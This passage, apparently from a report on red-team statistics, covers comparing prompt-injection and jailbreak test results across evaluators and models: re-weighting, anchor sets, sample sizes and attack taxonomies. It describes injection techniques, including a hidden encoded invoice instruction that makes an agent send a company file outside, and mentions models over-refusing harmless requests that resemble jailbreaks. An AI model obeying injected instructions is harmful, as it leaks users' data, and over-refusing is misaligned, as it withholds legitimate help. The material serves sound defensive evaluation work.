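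Re-weighting makes some figures less precise. System A's original 12% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, while its adjusted 22.5% has a margin of about 3.5 points because half the weight now comes from only 200 indirect attacks. The 6-point gap between the adjusted rates has a margin of about 4 points, so System B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks within a category were about equally hard in both tests. That may be false even for well-known benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which use different techniques for indirect injection. If the reports also give results by technique, the buyer can re-weight by technique, provided there are enough attacks of each kind.

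### Who should choose the weights

An evaluator's mix of attacks may only reflect which prompts were available, so there is no special reason to treat it as the standard. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate for some wider population of attacks, so choosing weights means deciding which population matters. Buyers could base the weights on past incidents, their own use of the system, or the worst case.

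Past incidents show what attackers actually do, but records are sparse, even for prompt injection, and the mix of attacks changes. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers saw malicious prompt injection attempts rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers found no particularly sophisticated attacks but expected attacks to become more sophisticated. Weights based on those months would favour systems that resist simple attacks. Attackers also respond to defences, so a company that blocks typed attacks should expect more of the other kind.

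Weights based on the buyer's own use are usually better for choosing a product. A public chatbot that reads no outside documents faces mostly typed attacks, while an email assistant for trusted employees faces mostly indirect ones. The buyer should write the weights down before seeing the results, because weights chosen afterwards can easily be made to favour a preferred vendor.

Trying several sets of weights also helps. *aiXamine* (2026) re-ranked models on safety, security and privacy under six stakeholder profiles and 10,000 random weightings. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. A buyer who sees the same pattern can rule out the bottom tier with some confidence and choose among the rest on other grounds.

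A worst-case comparison uses each system's weakest category instead of its average, which gives 40% for System A and 30% for System B. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) favours this view of robustness because an attacker needs only one technique that works. It cites tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers restricted the attacker to one kind of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't exploit it fully.

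A worst-case figure covers only the techniques tested, and it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a test has ten categories of ten attacks each, and every attack has a 10% chance of success. About half the time, at least one category will show a success rate of 30% or more. The weakest category's success rate is still a useful second figure beside the weighted average, as long as the report gives the number of attacks in that category.

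### Thousands of versions of one attack

Evaluators can also distort the mix without noticing by including many copies of the same attack. Zorz (2026) raised this problem in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, published in Help Net Security on 20 November. When a vendor advertises tests against thousands of successful attacks, Zorz suggests considering how many were the same attack.

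*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when they succeed. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful injections to teach it to resist them.

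Finally, they tested both copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that the training had not included. They recorded the highest of the three success rates for each copy:

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest attack success rate after retraining | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |

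PISmith, the tool that found more attacks, produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues also tried a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies correct actions. PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

The evidence is weaker than "three of four" makes it sound. Outside the main comparison, the gaps were one or two tasks out of 40. Even in the main comparison, 11 tasks against 19, the difference of 20 points has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points if the two results are treated as independent, though the margin could be smaller because both copies faced the same tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots. The experiment is good evidence that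 a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues at least partly blame repetition. A tool that finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

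To check for repetition, the researchers had a language model extract the strategies from each tool's successful injections. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. A new tool that the researchers rewarded for finding unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60. All the unseen attacks came from one family, so the scores may not apply to other families.

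Other researchers have seen automated attackers lose variety in the same way. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model three times against a defender that was also learning. By the end of each run, the attacker's success rate on its first try had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The average distance between its attacks on the same goal, measured by a model that represents meaning as numbers, had fallen to 61–63% of its original value. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a tool that learns attack strategies, in which two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the stored examples.

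Near-duplicates affect a test report in two ways. They give one technique a large hidden weight in the overall rate, and they make the result look more precise than it is. Survey statisticians correct the second problem with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the number of versions of each technique, and ρ measures how similar the results are across versions of the same technique, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Suppose a firm runs 3,000 attacks, using 100 versions of each of 30 techniques, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. If 10% of the attacks succeed, the 95% margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 3,000 independent attacks.

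An evaluator can reduce both problems by calculating a rate for each technique and then averaging those rates. This requires a way to recognise duplicates. Tava counts two attacks on the same goal as near-duplicates if their numerical representations have a similarity above 0.95. This catches a prompt with a few words changed but can miss the same trick in completely new wording. Technique labels, such as those in PIAtlas, are better for finding reworded tricks, although people don't always agree on the finer labels.

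The number of distinct techniques that worked is also worth reporting. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which a search that kept improving known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81, so a developer would learn more from it.

### When re-weighting fails

A buyer can't use re-weighting to compare two reports with no category in common, such as one on poisoned emails and one on typed jailbreaks. If the reports share some categories, the buyer can compare only those. Giving an untested category a weight of zero is honest only if the buyer doesn't face that kind of attack.

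Adjustment also fails when a report gives no results by category, because the range of possible adjusted rates that a buyer can calculate from a total is often too wide to tell two products apart. If the report gives rates by category but no counts, the buyer can calculate an adjusted rate but not its margin of error.

Differences between the systems tested are harder to adjust for. If one evaluator attacked a bare model and the other a finished product, adjusting both results to the same mix of attacks won't show whether the model or the product's filters caused the remaining gap. It also won't remove the effects of different attempt budgets or judges, which can't be corrected for if the evaluators kept too few records.

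### Linking tests with an anchor set

When adjustment fails, both evaluators can run the same set of attacks, called an anchor set, with the same judge and budget. Their results on this set are directly comparable, and a method from educational testing can use them to link the evaluators' other results.

Exam boards often need to compare students who took different exams, so they can put some of the same questions in both. If one group does better on the shared questions, its students are probably stronger, and the board can take that into account when it judges how hard the remaining questions were. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that either shared questions or shared test-takers can link two tests. For AI tests, the questions are attacks and the test-takers are systems.

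Linking often relies on the Rasch model, which gives each system an ability θ and each attack a difficulty β:

probability of resisting = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The odds of resisting an attack depend only on the difference between θ and β, so moving from one system to another multiplies those odds by the same factor for every attack.

This simplified example treats all the attacks within a set as equally hard. System A resists 80% of the anchor attacks, or odds of 4 to 1, and System B resists 90%, or 9 to 1, so System B's odds are 2.25 times as high. System A also resisted 70% of its evaluator's private attacks, or odds of about 2.33 to 1. Nobody has tried those attacks on System B, but multiplying System A's odds by 2.25 gives 5.25 to 1, so we would expect System B to resist 84% of them.

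This prediction depends on the anchor attacks being equally familiar to both systems, so neither developer can have trained on them. The anchor attacks also have to resemble the private attacks, because a system's results on shared role-play prompts are weak evidence of how well it resists poisoned web pages. Most importantly, an attack that is hard for one system to resist has to be relatively hard for the others too.

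Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built a working anchor set and tested how well these assumptions hold. To measure refusal of harmful requests, they combined plain requests with jailbreak techniques and kept 293 prompts. They ran each prompt 40 times on nine open models to estimate its difficulty. When they repeated the estimates leaving out one model at a time, the order of difficulty hardly changed. The typical prompt's estimated difficulty changed enough to shift a 50% chance of refusal by about 3 percentage points, but for one prompt in 20 the shift was about 11 points or more. These changes were larger than chance would explain, so the prompts weren't equally hard for every kind of model.

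The scale was less reliable for stronger models. Of five new models that Wang and colleagues tested, three refused harmful requests better than any of the original nine. The anchor set had few prompts difficult enough to place them accurately, so the researchers searched for prompts that each new model refused about half the time, ran those prompts on the original nine models, and added them to the scale. An anchor set for current products would need similar additions as the products improve.

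Individual attacks can also favour one family of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions that are unexpectedly easy or hard for particular families and builds a subset without the worst of them. It weights the remaining questions to preserve the original balance between groups of questions. If 20 questions stand in for a group of 200, each counts ten times. Evaluators could weight attacks the same way when they cut a large set down to an anchor set small enough to run.

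Evaluators could instead link their tests by running them on the same systems, but two commercial reports are unlikely to have enough systems in common. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), detecting a 10% departure in the relationship between two versions of a benchmark would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, even under favourable assumptions.

### Attacks adapted to one system

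Adaptive attacks fit the Rasch model poorly because the attacker looks for a particular system's weaknesses. An attack developed against System A may be easy for every other system to resist, so it has no single difficulty across systems. In the public red-teaming competition with 272,000 attempts, participants produced 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. An anchor set made from those attacks would make the Qwen model look uniquely weak.

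An anchor set should therefore come from attacks developed against neither system, or against both with equal effort. Evaluators can check whether existing attacks are adapted to one system by trying them on the other. Suppose attacks developed against System A succeed 40% of the time on A and 10% on B, while attacks developed against System B succeed 38% of the time on B and 12% on A. The systems seem about equally robust, and most of the difference within each set comes from the attacks being adapted to the system they were developed against. A buyer who saw results from only one set would think one system was far safer.

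### How many attacks to run

Small tests often can't separate systems that differ by a few points. Suppose 300 independent attacks on each of two systems succeed 10% and 15% of the time. The 95% margin for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) = 0.053, or 5.3 points

The difference is 5 points, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points and includes zero. The second system may well be weaker, but this test doesn't establish that.

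About 335 attacks per system would bring the margin just below 5 points. That is still too few for planning a test, because the observed difference could easily come out smaller than the true one. The last column below gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| True success rates | 95% margin with 300 attacks per system | Attacks needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 5.7 points | About 200 |
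| 10% and 15% | 5.3 points | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 5.0 points | About 3,800 |
| 1% and 2% | 1.9 points | About 2,300 |

These numbers assume independent attacks, so near-duplicates don't count in full.

An anchor set can reduce the number of attacks needed because both systems face the same attacks. Suppose that, of 300 shared attacks, 25 succeed against both systems, 5 succeed only against the first and 20 only against the second. The rates are still 10% and 15%, but the margin for the difference falls to about 3.2 points, which is smaller than the 5-point difference and so enough to separate the systems. The margin falls because attacks with the same result on both systems no longer add noise to the comparison. This advantage disappears if success against one system doesn't help predict success against the other. To calculate the smaller margin, the buyer needs the results for each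 attack, not just the two totals.

### Fixed sets and adaptive attackers

Everyone can run a fixed set of prompts in the same way, but it gets out of date, and developers can train on it. Developers can benefit even without the exact prompts. Maple and colleagues point out that a system can learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse anything that looks like one, including harmless requests. This could be one reason three of the eight models in MLCommons v1.0 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. Judge errors and the models' failure to understand the altered prompts could also have contributed.

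Keeping attacks secret slows this down. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack set, partly to limit overfitting, but keeps the evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review it. Two commercial evaluators could do something similar by having a third party hold the anchor set and run it on both systems.

Adaptive attackers are more realistic, since a real attacker can change a prompt that fails. But their results depend on the attacker's skill, tools and luck. The public competition drew more than 400 participants, according to CAISI, and a second one would attract different people with different ideas. Automated attacks are easier to repeat, although two runs can still produce different attacks. An evaluator should name the attacking model, keep its settings and budget the same for every system tested, and report how much the results vary between runs.

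As a compromise, Damianakis and Psounis fix the list of techniques but let the wording vary. In each scenario, their tool has a language model write an injection for each of PIAtlas's 132 sub-techniques, then rework the failures using a judge's feedback. In AgentDojo's scenarios, it got at least one success with over 90% of PIAtlas's techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while none of the other attackers they tried exceeded 65%. Part of this advantage comes from measuring coverage with the same list the tool works through. A shared list is still useful for comparing systems, because every technique is tested on each of them.

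A buyer who can afford both kinds of test should get both and keep the results separate. The fixed set shows which system did better under the same conditions, and the adaptive test shows how well each holds up when someone tries to break it. Averaging the two results would hide the weakness of a system that had learned to resist little beyond the attacks in the fixed set.

The fixed set also needs new attacks from time to time. If the evaluators replace a third of it each year, the remaining two-thirds still link the old results to the new ones. The new attacks can also reveal whether a system was trained on the old set. If a system's attack success rate falls from 20% to 4% on the old attacks but is still 18% on new ones of similar difficulty, the developer has probably blocked those particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

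## Comparing published results on the same models

Published success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 range from 0% to 72.5%. The 0% comes from a July 2026 browser test in which Anthropic had switched on its strongest safeguards. The 72.5% comes from a coding test that Anthropic reported in September, where an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's reasoning switched off, the attacker succeeded at least once in 29 of them. Both figures are correct, but a buyer can't use either to compare Opus 5 with a rival.

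Three models have results from at least three evaluators: Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has already released successors to the two GPT models and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, but evaluators have had less time to test newer models.

### Four tests of indirect injection

The newest test is *FrontierBreach*, which the security company PromptArmor published in November 2026. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. A typical task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy.

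Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in its public competitions. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers helped build the benchmark, but Gray Swan runs it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from the edition that covers the first two quarters of 2026. Anthropic counts 1,804 attacks and OpenAI counts 1,810, so they may have used slightly different sets.

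Each developer also runs its own tests. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Anthropic has professional red-teamers attack an agent that works in a web browser.

| | PromptArmor | Gray Swan's benchmark | OpenAI's own test | Anthropic's browser test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the outcome | Security company that advertises its high success rates | Sells red-teaming; developers publish the results | Makes Astra and Sol | Makes Opus 5 |
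| Categories | Data theft, ransomware, unauthorised changes to systems | Data theft, data destruction, system compromise, unintended payments | One total for indirect injection | One total for browser attacks |
| How attacks arrive | Added to professional tasks | In content read during coding, computer use and tool use | In third-party content | In web pages |
| Success rule | A fixed check | The agent takes a harmful action | The agent fails to resist | A program confirms that the injection worked |
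| Attempts | "k=5" | 15 per scenario | Average over single queries | 10 per scenario, counted singly |
| System under test | Models at medium effort | Opus 5 without injection safeguards; Astra with safeguards on | Not given with the result | Opus 5 in the Claude Cowork product, without safeguards |
| Number of attacks | 210 results per model | About 1,800, in 37 scenarios | Not given with the result | 129 scenarios |
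| Rate for Opus 5 | 10.0% | 4.8% | No result | 3.70% |
| Rate for GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.21% | No result |
| Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 27.0% | 3.77% | No result |

The figure of 210 is an inference from PromptArmor's leaderboard, where every rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, such as 21 for Opus 5 and 70 for Sol. The label "k=5" could mean that attackers had five tries at each of 210 cases, which would make the rates per goal, or that PromptArmor ran 42 cases five times each, which would make them per attempt. PromptArmor writes that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of "test cases" across its first 21 models, which suggests that the rates are per goal.

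Gray Swan's rule for counting an attack as successful is also unclear. In the original competition, which had 272,000 attempts, an attack generally succeeded only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of the benchmark don't mention concealment. If the benchmark kept that requirement, its success rates would be lower than if it counted the harmful action alone.

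Identical figures can also mislead. In that competition, 8.5% of single attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of the 13 models. Astra's result is much better, because its 8.5% is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, using attacks that Gray Swan had picked for working on several models.

Category names can also mislead. OpenAI reports a "data exfiltration" rate of 4.3% for Astra in simulated workplaces, close to its results for injection. But the workplace tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to test whether the agent would leak data by mistake. In a buyer's crosswalk, they belong in a separate row from tests in which an attacker tries to steal a file.

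### The claim about Gemini 4 Carbon

PromptArmor calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, the newest Google model on its leaderboard. Few others had been able to test the model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported on 29 October that Google was limiting access to vetted defenders for the time being. Google's score of 88.2% for Carbon on SEC-bench Pro isn't comparable with the FrontierBreach results, because SEC-bench Pro measures skill at security work, not resistance to injection.

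Carbon's rate is 2.4%, or 5 successes in 210, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that attackers can sometimes hijack Carbon. Carbon also did better than Opus 5 on this test, since the gap between them is 7.6 points and the margin of error on that gap is about 5. Its lead over the related Gemini 4 Argon is only four results, which could easily be chance. If PromptArmor's claim is right, no other evaluator has a comparable success rate for Carbon, so a buyer can't check whether Carbon ranks first only because of the attacks PromptArmor chose.

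### PromptArmor and Gray Swan

Both evaluators found that Opus 5 resists indirect injection better than Sol. The attack success rates were 10.0% for Opus 5 and 33.3% for Sol in FrontierBreach, and 4.8% and 27.0% in Gray Swan's current edition. In July, Anthropic reported rates of 2.0% and 20.0% from an older Gray Swan edition with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

In the July comparison, Opus 5 ran without additional safeguards, while Gray Swan tested the rival models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped Sol, so this difference can't explain Opus 5's lead.

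The size of the lead is much less certain. Sol's rate was ten times Opus 5's in the older edition, between five and six times in the current one, and a little over three times in FrontierBreach. The gap looks steadier in percentage points (18, 22 and 23), but nothing in the tests' design would keep it constant. A buyer can conclude only that the difference is large.

The two reports don't show whether Opus 5 or Astra did better. PromptArmor has Astra slightly ahead, with 16 successful attacks against it and 21 against Opus 5, but the margin of error is more than twice that difference. Gray Swan's figures put Opus 5 ahead by 3.7 points. That gap is also small, because with 37 scenarios, changing one from never succeeding to always succeeding would move the average by 2.7 points. The two Gray Swan figures also come from separate system cards, and OpenAI had safeguards on for Astra while Anthropic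 left its injection safeguards off.

To rank the two models, a buyer would need results for both on each scenario, under the same safeguards. Results for each kind of task would also help. Anthropic reports that most successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 came in computer use, where the rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. A company that only wants a coding agent would care little about the computer-use rate. OpenAI gives one combined rate for Astra. In June, VentureBeat wrote that other developers' cards didn't offer a breakdown by type of task like Anthropic's.

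Opus 5's rate was about twice as high in FrontierBreach as in Gray Swan's benchmark, while Astra's was slightly lower. So FrontierBreach isn't simply a harder version of Gray Swan's benchmark, and no single factor converts one test's rates into the other's.

The documented differences don't fully explain why Opus 5 did worse in FrontierBreach. Its margin there runs from 5.8% to 14.2%, and the low end is just above Gray Swan's 4.8%. The limit on attempts should have helped Opus 5 in FrontierBreach, since PromptArmor apparently allowed no more than five tries and Gray Swan allowed 15. PromptArmor's attacks are newer, its tasks may be longer, and it ran the models at medium effort, whereas Gray Swan's run used extended reasoning. Anthropic's standard filters were also active in Gray Swan's test. Any of these other differences could have contributed.

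To separate such causes, an evaluator has to change one condition at a time on the same model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes an "isolated-variable" method of this kind from a study of 14 models with an adaptive attacker. The method could show, for instance, how much of the gap comes from effort settings, which a comparison of two finished reports that differ in several ways cannot show.

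### OpenAI's own test and the outside tests

OpenAI's test found an attack success rate of 3.77% on Sol, while PromptArmor's found 33.3%, almost nine times as high. In the older edition of Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's figure. Allowing fifteen attempts with the same set of attacks raised the rate to 20.0%. The current edition has more attacks and scenarios, and its rate is 27.0%, within PromptArmor's margin of 26.6% to 40.0%. The number of attempts could therefore account for most of the difference between OpenAI's result and Gray Swan's, and the choice of attacks for the rest.

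The extra attempts can't explain Astra's result, however. If single attempts succeed 0.21% of the time, 15 attempts per scenario can succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's figure is 8.5%. Gray Swan's test must have been harder for Astra in some other way.

One possible reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist injections and then tested the result with GPT-Red's automated evaluations. OpenAI produced half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it mentions no such precaution for its injection tests. Astra may have learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red produces better than attacks written by people, although OpenAI's published figures can't confirm this. A test with 99.79% resistance also has little room to show further progress. OpenAI has already retired two older injection tests because recent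 models had saturated them.

All three evaluators still agree that Astra is more robust than Sol, and in PromptArmor's results the difference is too large to be chance. They disagree about how much more robust it is: Sol's rate was about 18 times Astra's in OpenAI's test, but only about three times in Gray Swan's and four times in PromptArmor's. Some of this disagreement comes from the number of attempts allowed, because extra attempts tend to narrow the ratio between two models. In the older edition of Gray Swan's test, Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt and ten times after 15. Gray Swan's and PromptArmor's figures are the better guide for a buyer who expects attacks that OpenAI didn't train against.

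OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests rank Sol and the two less capable GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, in opposite orders of resistance to attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks in OpenAI's test succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Gray Swan's older edition, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%, respectively.

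OpenAI's three rates are within one percentage point of each other, so a buyer would need to know the number of queries to judge whether their order is meaningful. Gray Swan's 24-point gap between Sol and Luna is much less likely to be due to chance. The number of attempts allowed might explain part of the reversal. If Luna fails occasionally across many scenarios, it could resist most single attempts but still fail in many scenarios within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's single-attempt rates for Terra and Luna would help test this. Until those are available, the two reports together don't support ranking the three models, though Gray Swan's report alone is a reason for caution about Luna.

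### PromptArmor and Anthropic's browser test

Opus 5's rate was 10.0% in PromptArmor's test and 3.70% in Anthropic's browser test, but Anthropic's figure counts single attempts. Counted by scenario, the attackers succeeded in 11 of 129, or 8.5%, which is within PromptArmor's margin of error. The two results don't conflict, but the agreement may be accidental because Anthropic's test used web pages and PromptArmor's used professional tasks. Anthropic tested only its own models this way, so these results can't be used to compare Opus 5 with Astra or Sol.

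The browser test also shows how much safeguards can matter. With Anthropic's "auto mode", which screens incoming content and blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. A buyer who will use the model in that product should give this result more weight than PromptArmor's, but a buyer who will connect the model to other software without these safeguards shouldn't rely on it.

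### Anthropic's July and September results

Even a single developer can publish different results for the same model. Anthropic's July and September cards both report how Gray Swan's automated attacker performed in coding tasks. Against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in the July card and 2.68% in the September card. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 13 to 27 out of 40.

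A stronger attacker probably doesn't explain the difference, because the results for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, hardly changed. Both times, the attacker succeeded against it in about 0.3% of attempts and in 7 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic corrected a labelling error between the two cards, but the error affected only runs that were supposed to have reasoning switched off.

The most likely cause is a change in the system under test. The September tests were the first in which Anthropic's filters could pass requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had an attack success rate of 7.03% in July's version of the test. If both models kept their July rates, sending a third of the requests to Opus 4.8 would be enough to produce the new figure. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 an easier target.

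Such fallbacks don't always matter. In Gray Swan's benchmark, four of the five breaks happened when Fable 5.1 answered directly, and the break rates were almost the same for both routes, at 0.07% for Fable 5.1 and 0.06% for the fallback. The same system card also covers Anthropic's own attack tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Fable 5.1, reports that every successful break in those tests ran on the fallback model.

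Comparisons can also easily go wrong when results cover different versions of a model. Gray Swan reports a rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts for Fable 5.1, while PromptArmor reports 10.0% for Fable 5.2. Because both the test and the model changed, the tenfold gap is no evidence that the newer version is weaker.

### Whether the order is steadier than the rates

The order of models is more dependable than their rates when the models are far apart. Sol's rate ranged from 3.77% to 33.3% across the evaluators in the table, yet Sol ranked behind Opus 5 and Astra whenever an evaluator tested it alongside either one. The order is no more dependable than the rates when models are close together, as Opus 5 and Astra are.

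Changing the type of task can also rearrange models that are far apart. Anthropic's July card has four tests of the same three Claude models, all with reasoning on and without additional safeguards:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.54% | 0.82% | 2.25% |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% |
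| Browser use, per attempt | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 comes last in the first two tests and first in the other two. The differences in coding are small, but Mythos 5's rate in the browser test is about 32 times Sonnet 5's. Mythos 5 does better than Sonnet 5 in computer use. A buyer who chose between them on Gray Swan's overall result could pick the much weaker model for browsing.

Claims that a model is the most robust have the same limits, and they also go out of date. In September, Anthropic wrote that all its models in Gray Swan's benchmark were substantially more robust than other frontier models. The strongest rival in that comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure for Astra is lower, at 8.5%. Two months after Anthropic's statement, PromptArmor's leaderboard ranked Carbon, Argon and Astra above every Claude model.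 Carbon's lead over the two Claude models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, is larger than its margin of error, but Astra's is not.

Rankings can also change with typed attacks, as they did in Cisco's tests between single messages and longer conversations. A buyer can rely on a ranking more safely when the gap between models is wide, evaluators using different attacks agree on the ranking, and at least one of them tested the models on the kind of task the product will perform.

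## Choosing a shared vocabulary for attacks

A buyer who compares PromptArmor's results with OpenAI's or Anthropic's has to work out how the evaluators' categories relate to each other. If evaluators described their attacks in the same terms, someone could do most of that work once. Evaluators could still choose their own attacks and headings, as long as they also described each attack in the shared terms.

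### What a common scheme needs

A common scheme needs identifiers that keep their meaning. OWASP's numbers are also ranks, so a number can refer to a different entry when the ranking changes. A permanent identifier would also link the 29 names researchers have used for GCG. When the maintainers retire an entry, they should keep it in the list with a pointer to its replacement, and never reuse its number.

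Evaluators also need to record each attack's properties separately. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses nine yes-or-no properties for indirect injections. These include whether the user can see the injected text, whether a person could understand it without decoding it, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it is meant to change the agent's memory.

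Some of these properties depend on the system and the user's task as well as the text. For example, an emailed instruction comes from a trusted source if a colleague sent it and company policy treats internal email as trusted, but from an untrusted source if an outsider sent the same instruction. For properties that concern an attack's effects, Chang and colleagues label what the attacker intended, so an attack keeps the same label on every model, even if some models carry it out incorrectly.

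Evaluators need written rules for classifying borderline cases. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the candidate categories for OWASP's 2026 list, then checked samples by hand. They found that 93% of the labels for prompt injection were right, compared with 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, mostly because the models confused those weaknesses with poisoned data and similar problems.

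Only 31% of the labels for exposure of hidden context were correct. Attackers often expose an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so many incidents fit both categories. A scheme with separate properties for method and aim lets the tester record both, with injection as the method and exposure as the aim.

Old results also need to remain understandable when categories change. In 2020 MITRE reorganised ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer networks, into techniques and sub-techniques. The number for attacks that use PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, changed from T1086 to T1059.001, and MITRE published a table matching old numbers to new ones. NIST will need a similar table if the final version of its 2026 draft renumbers the 2025 entries. If a category splits in two, a table can't show where each old attack belongs, so evaluators also need records of individual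 attacks.

### One attack under three designs

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an encoded instruction in white text on a white background. An agent processing the invoice decodes the instruction and sends a company file to an outside address.

A single tree gives each attack one place, so the invoice goes under either encoding or indirect injection, depending on how the tree sorts attacks. Every attack counts once, so the totals add up, but a company can't find out how often encoded text in documents gets past its filters. Adding a branch for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, since six techniques, four routes and five aims would need 120 branches.

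Classifying each attack by several independent properties lets evaluators record combinations. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an injection into seven components, including the "carrier" (the harmless-looking content around the instruction), the concealment and the payload. Readers can then count all the attacks with a given property, or only those that combine two properties.

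However, each combination contains few attacks. The nine properties of Chang and colleagues have 512 possible combinations, so a test with 1,000 attacks would average about two for each. Looking at the properties two at a time is more practical, and gives 144 pairs of values, such as "hidden" with "needs decoding". Chang and colleagues found that nine existing benchmarks combined had no attack for 19 of these pairs. In principle, six well-chosen attacks could include every pair at least once, but measuring a success rate for each pair would take far more attacks.

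Describing each attack by more properties also gives evaluators more chances to disagree. If two evaluators agree on each of nine properties 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across properties, they will agree on the whole description only 63% of the time.

A layered scheme has broad categories for managers and finer details for testers. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) collects 284 attacks on AI agents from 98 sources and assigns each to one of eight primary classes. Separate fields record details such as how the attack arrives, what activates it and which of the agent's abilities it abuses. The invoice attack is classed as "prompt injection and action hijacking", but under the scheme's written rules it would be classed as memory poisoning if it depended on the agent saving the instruction in its long-term memory.

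The schemes record the invoice's three distinctive features as follows:

| Scheme | White text | Encoding | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.7, a single tree | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Chang and colleagues, nine properties | Hidden | Needs decoding | Only whether the system trusts the source |
| McHugh, seven components | Concealment | Concealment | Carrier, with indirect delivery |
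| PIAtlas, technique only | Set aside as delivery | Obfuscation | Set aside as delivery |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, layered | No separate field | No separate field | Delivery channel |

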